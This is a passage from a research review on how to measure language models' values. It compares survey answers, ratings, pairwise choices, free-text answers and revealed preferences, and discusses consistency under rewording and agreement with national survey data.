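The survey answers may still be meaningful despite the low correlations. A person who values family highly may, for other reasons, prefer a good care home to moving frail parents into a small flat. Noise in the answers and ratings lowers the correlation further. But the test was also lenient in one respect, because rating an action is still a statement of opinion. If a model's survey answers correlate poorly even with its ratings, there is little reason to expect them to predict its real choices.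 Didenko and colleagues cite a similar result from Kovač and colleagues, who found correlations below 0.3 between models' measured values and their behaviour in a donation task.

### Ratings, choices and free answers to the same situation

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, separated several kinds of evidence that other studies often merge. They tested 35 configurations of open models, 15 of them without chat training, on 5,144 situations. For each situation, the models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between two responses shown in both orders, and wrote their own answer. Each model also completed the Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which respondents say how much they resemble people in short descriptions.

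For a situation about divorce, the Chinese model GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and building a support network. When the responses were compared in pairs, it chose a different one, regardless of the order in which they appeared. In free text, it recommended getting a divorce lawyer, making a plan and gathering resources. Averaging the three results would hide that each task brought out a different priority.

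To compare the results, the researchers expressed them as profiles of psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security, power and benevolence. A model's profile ranks these values by importance.

| Profiles compared | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 |
| Choices and free answers | 0.50 |
| Ratings and free answers | 0.43 |
| Questionnaire and free answers | 0.04 |

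The last figure is limited evidence against questionnaires because it comes from only 14 configurations and the questionnaire's descriptions do not concern the same matters as the situations. Ratings of the same situations did much better. The scoring of the free answers is also a weak point, since the main scoring program found no value in almost half of them, while four alternatives found at least one in over 96%. People agreed only moderately about which values 200 of the texts expressed. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore treat all the comparisons with free answers as descriptive.

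The models' choices give firmer evidence because they need no such scoring. In 17 configurations with enough usable answers, models tended to choose the response they had rated higher, and this held in all four sets of situations. In the ten configurations that passed every check the researchers had set in advance, models typically chose the higher-rated response in about 73% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Answers in one closed format therefore predict answers in another fairly well.

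Models' free answers also had some link to their later choices. When shown their own answer beside a ready-made one, all 17 configurations that met the criteria preferred their own. This could show a stable priority, but models may also prefer their own style, or their answers may be more detailed.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) suggests that poor scoring is not the only cause of the gap. Across eight models, profiles from two versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire correlated at 0.74 on average. Profiles based on how likely the models were to generate different replies correlated with the two questionnaire profiles at only 0.31 and 0.28. Noise alone would explain the 0.31 only if the reliability of the generation profiles were as low as 0.31² / 0.74, or about 0.13, by the formula for the highest observable correlation. The differences also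 varied in direction from model to model, so the same correction would not work for all of them.

### Choices with consequences

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models by comparing the principles they express in general terms with their decisions in detailed scenarios. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that such decisions are still hypothetical. In a trolley problem, for example, the model's answer has no real effect, and the model can probably detect this.

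In one study, researchers had 20 models choose between two tasks and then carry out the chosen one. For example, a model might choose between alphabetizing a shorter or a longer list, or between two questions to answer. The models chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. The more capable a model was, the less often its preferences were circular (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). Some models had a strong position bias, which the researchers estimated and removed.

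These experiments show that models can have orderly preferences in choices that affect what they do next. They do not show whether a values survey would have predicted those preferences, because they compared tasks with one another. Questions that asked for an ethical judgement were among those all 20 models were least inclined to answer, so a survey that forces such judgements studies models doing something they would tend to avoid if they had a choice.

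Wang and colleagues also summarise two studies from 2026 that come closer to a direct test. Huang and colleagues found that different models reported almost identical values, far more alike than people's, but often did not behave in line with them. Yamin and colleagues found only moderate coherence between stated and revealed preferences.

The format also affects how well stated values appear to predict choices. In the dilemma test by Mahajan and colleagues, more capable models made choices that better matched their abstract rankings, but only when the abstract questions allowed neutral answers and the dilemmas did not. In that setup, the correlation between capability and match was 0.58 across 16 models. When every answer was forced, the correlation was −0.20 and indistinguishable from zero. Telling each model its own ranking before the dilemmas worsened the match for many models, including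 all those in the Claude family.

### The argument from inconsistency

Some researchers argue that if a model holds a value, its answers should stay the same when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. Models' answers often change under such rewording, so these researchers conclude that the survey has not measured a value at all, rather than that it has measured one imprecisely.

Moore and colleagues agree that having a value requires consistency. Moore explains in Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* that calling a person biased implies they will act somewhat similarly in a variety of circumstances. Khan and colleagues also ask whether cultural alignment is a property of the model or a product of the test.

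Taken literally, the requirement would also imply that people have no values. The Americans who named different priorities for a job with and without a card still had priorities. In Moore and colleagues' study, the larger models were at least as consistent as the 165 human participants, but the comparison favours the models because the people gave definite answers, while the researchers read the models' multiple-choice answers as probabilities. Someone who leans towards euthanasia by 60 to 40 may say yes to one wording and no to the next, which counts as a complete reversal, whereas a model that gives yes a probability of 60% both times counts as perfectly consistent. The human participants also answered only paraphrases and related questions on controversial American topics, so the study does not show how consistent people are between multiple choice and free text.

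The requirement is more plausible as a matter of degree, with answers varying less with the wording of a question than with the value it measures. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* points out that people's questionnaire profiles help predict their responses in realistic scenarios. This is independent evidence that people's answers reflect something real, even though they are unsteady. The evidence is much weaker for models, so the comparison with people only partly justifies surveys of models.

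Some changes to a question also change its meaning, so a model with firm values could answer the two versions differently. Examples include turning "How important is this to you?" into a claim about Germans, and asking whether euthanasia should be legal instead of whether it is moral. Reversing a list of options keeps the meaning, but many of the largest discrepancies between formats come from changes that don't.

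How often answers change when a question is paraphrased or its options are reordered depends on the model and the topic. Shen and colleagues and Moore and colleagues both found that larger models answer more consistently. If a 7-billion-parameter model reverses its view of euthanasia, that is therefore poor evidence that a much larger model's view of women's rights is unstable. But size does not guarantee consistency on every question, so researchers need to test for it on the questions they use.

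Even when answers change, a survey may still measure how models differ from each other. Suppose two models score 0.60 and 0.70 for secular values in one format, and 0.40 and 0.50 in another. Neither format gives a trustworthy level, but both show the same difference. GYROval's model rankings held up in roughly this way across roles and languages. Researchers still need to check that a ranking is stable, because Merzlyakova and colleagues found that some models swapped ranks when the format changed.

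A researcher can also limit the claim to one setting, as Chetvergov and colleagues do systematically. If a model's ratings predict its choices in both option orders, they report only that, not that the model values security. Such a claim can be true even if the model writes about something else in free text. But it is less useful to someone who wants to know how the model will advise users, and the narrower the setting, the weaker the reason to call the result a value.

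Inconsistency is therefore a sound argument against a broad claim, such as that a model "has German values", when that claim is based on one questionnaire in one format. It does not show that the model has no stable tendencies.

### Agreement with a population as evidence

Kabir and colleagues treat closer agreement with a country's survey results as a sign that free text is the better method. This would follow if the country's answers were the correct answers for the model, as they could be for a knowledge question about Germans. They are not the correct answers to a value question, because a model may not share German values, and an accurate test would then report low agreement.

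The role-play is a further complication, because a model can get better at imitating a man from Berlin without changing how it treats an ordinary user. The same applies to the survey respondents that Rystrøm and colleagues had models invent.

Partial credit can also reward vagueness. Suppose that countries' answers fall evenly over a ten-point scale. A model that answers at random earns 63% on average, while one that always answers 5 earns 72%. Free text contains more hedged replies, and if the judge model places these near the middle, partial credit can rise while exact matches do not. The results for Germany in English fit this pattern, with slightly more partial credit and fewer exact matches for unconstrained text, though it could have other causes. Kabir and colleagues examined disagreements between GPT-4o and the human reviewers and found that the reviewers often struggled to turn a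 hedged reply about God or abortion into a number, while GPT-4o did so readily.

An agreement score doesn't capture everything that free text adds. Between 4.75% and 7% of the free-text replies for Germany and the United States fitted no point on the scale, for example because the model called a person's relationship with God a private matter. There were no such replies for Bangladesh or, in a later test, for the Philippines. A closed question would have recorded a number for every reply and hidden this difference between countries. Kabir and colleagues see the difference as a reflection of societies that prize individual choice. Chat training could equally have taught the model to reply this way about Western settings, and four countries are too few to tell.

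A fairer test would judge both formats against a separate outcome, such as how the model responds to an ordinary request. A researcher could ask a model for its view on abortion, once on a scale and once in an essay, then ask it to advise a pregnant student and see which answer better predicted the advice. If the essay did, that would be evidence for free text, whether or not the model's views resembled those of Germans.
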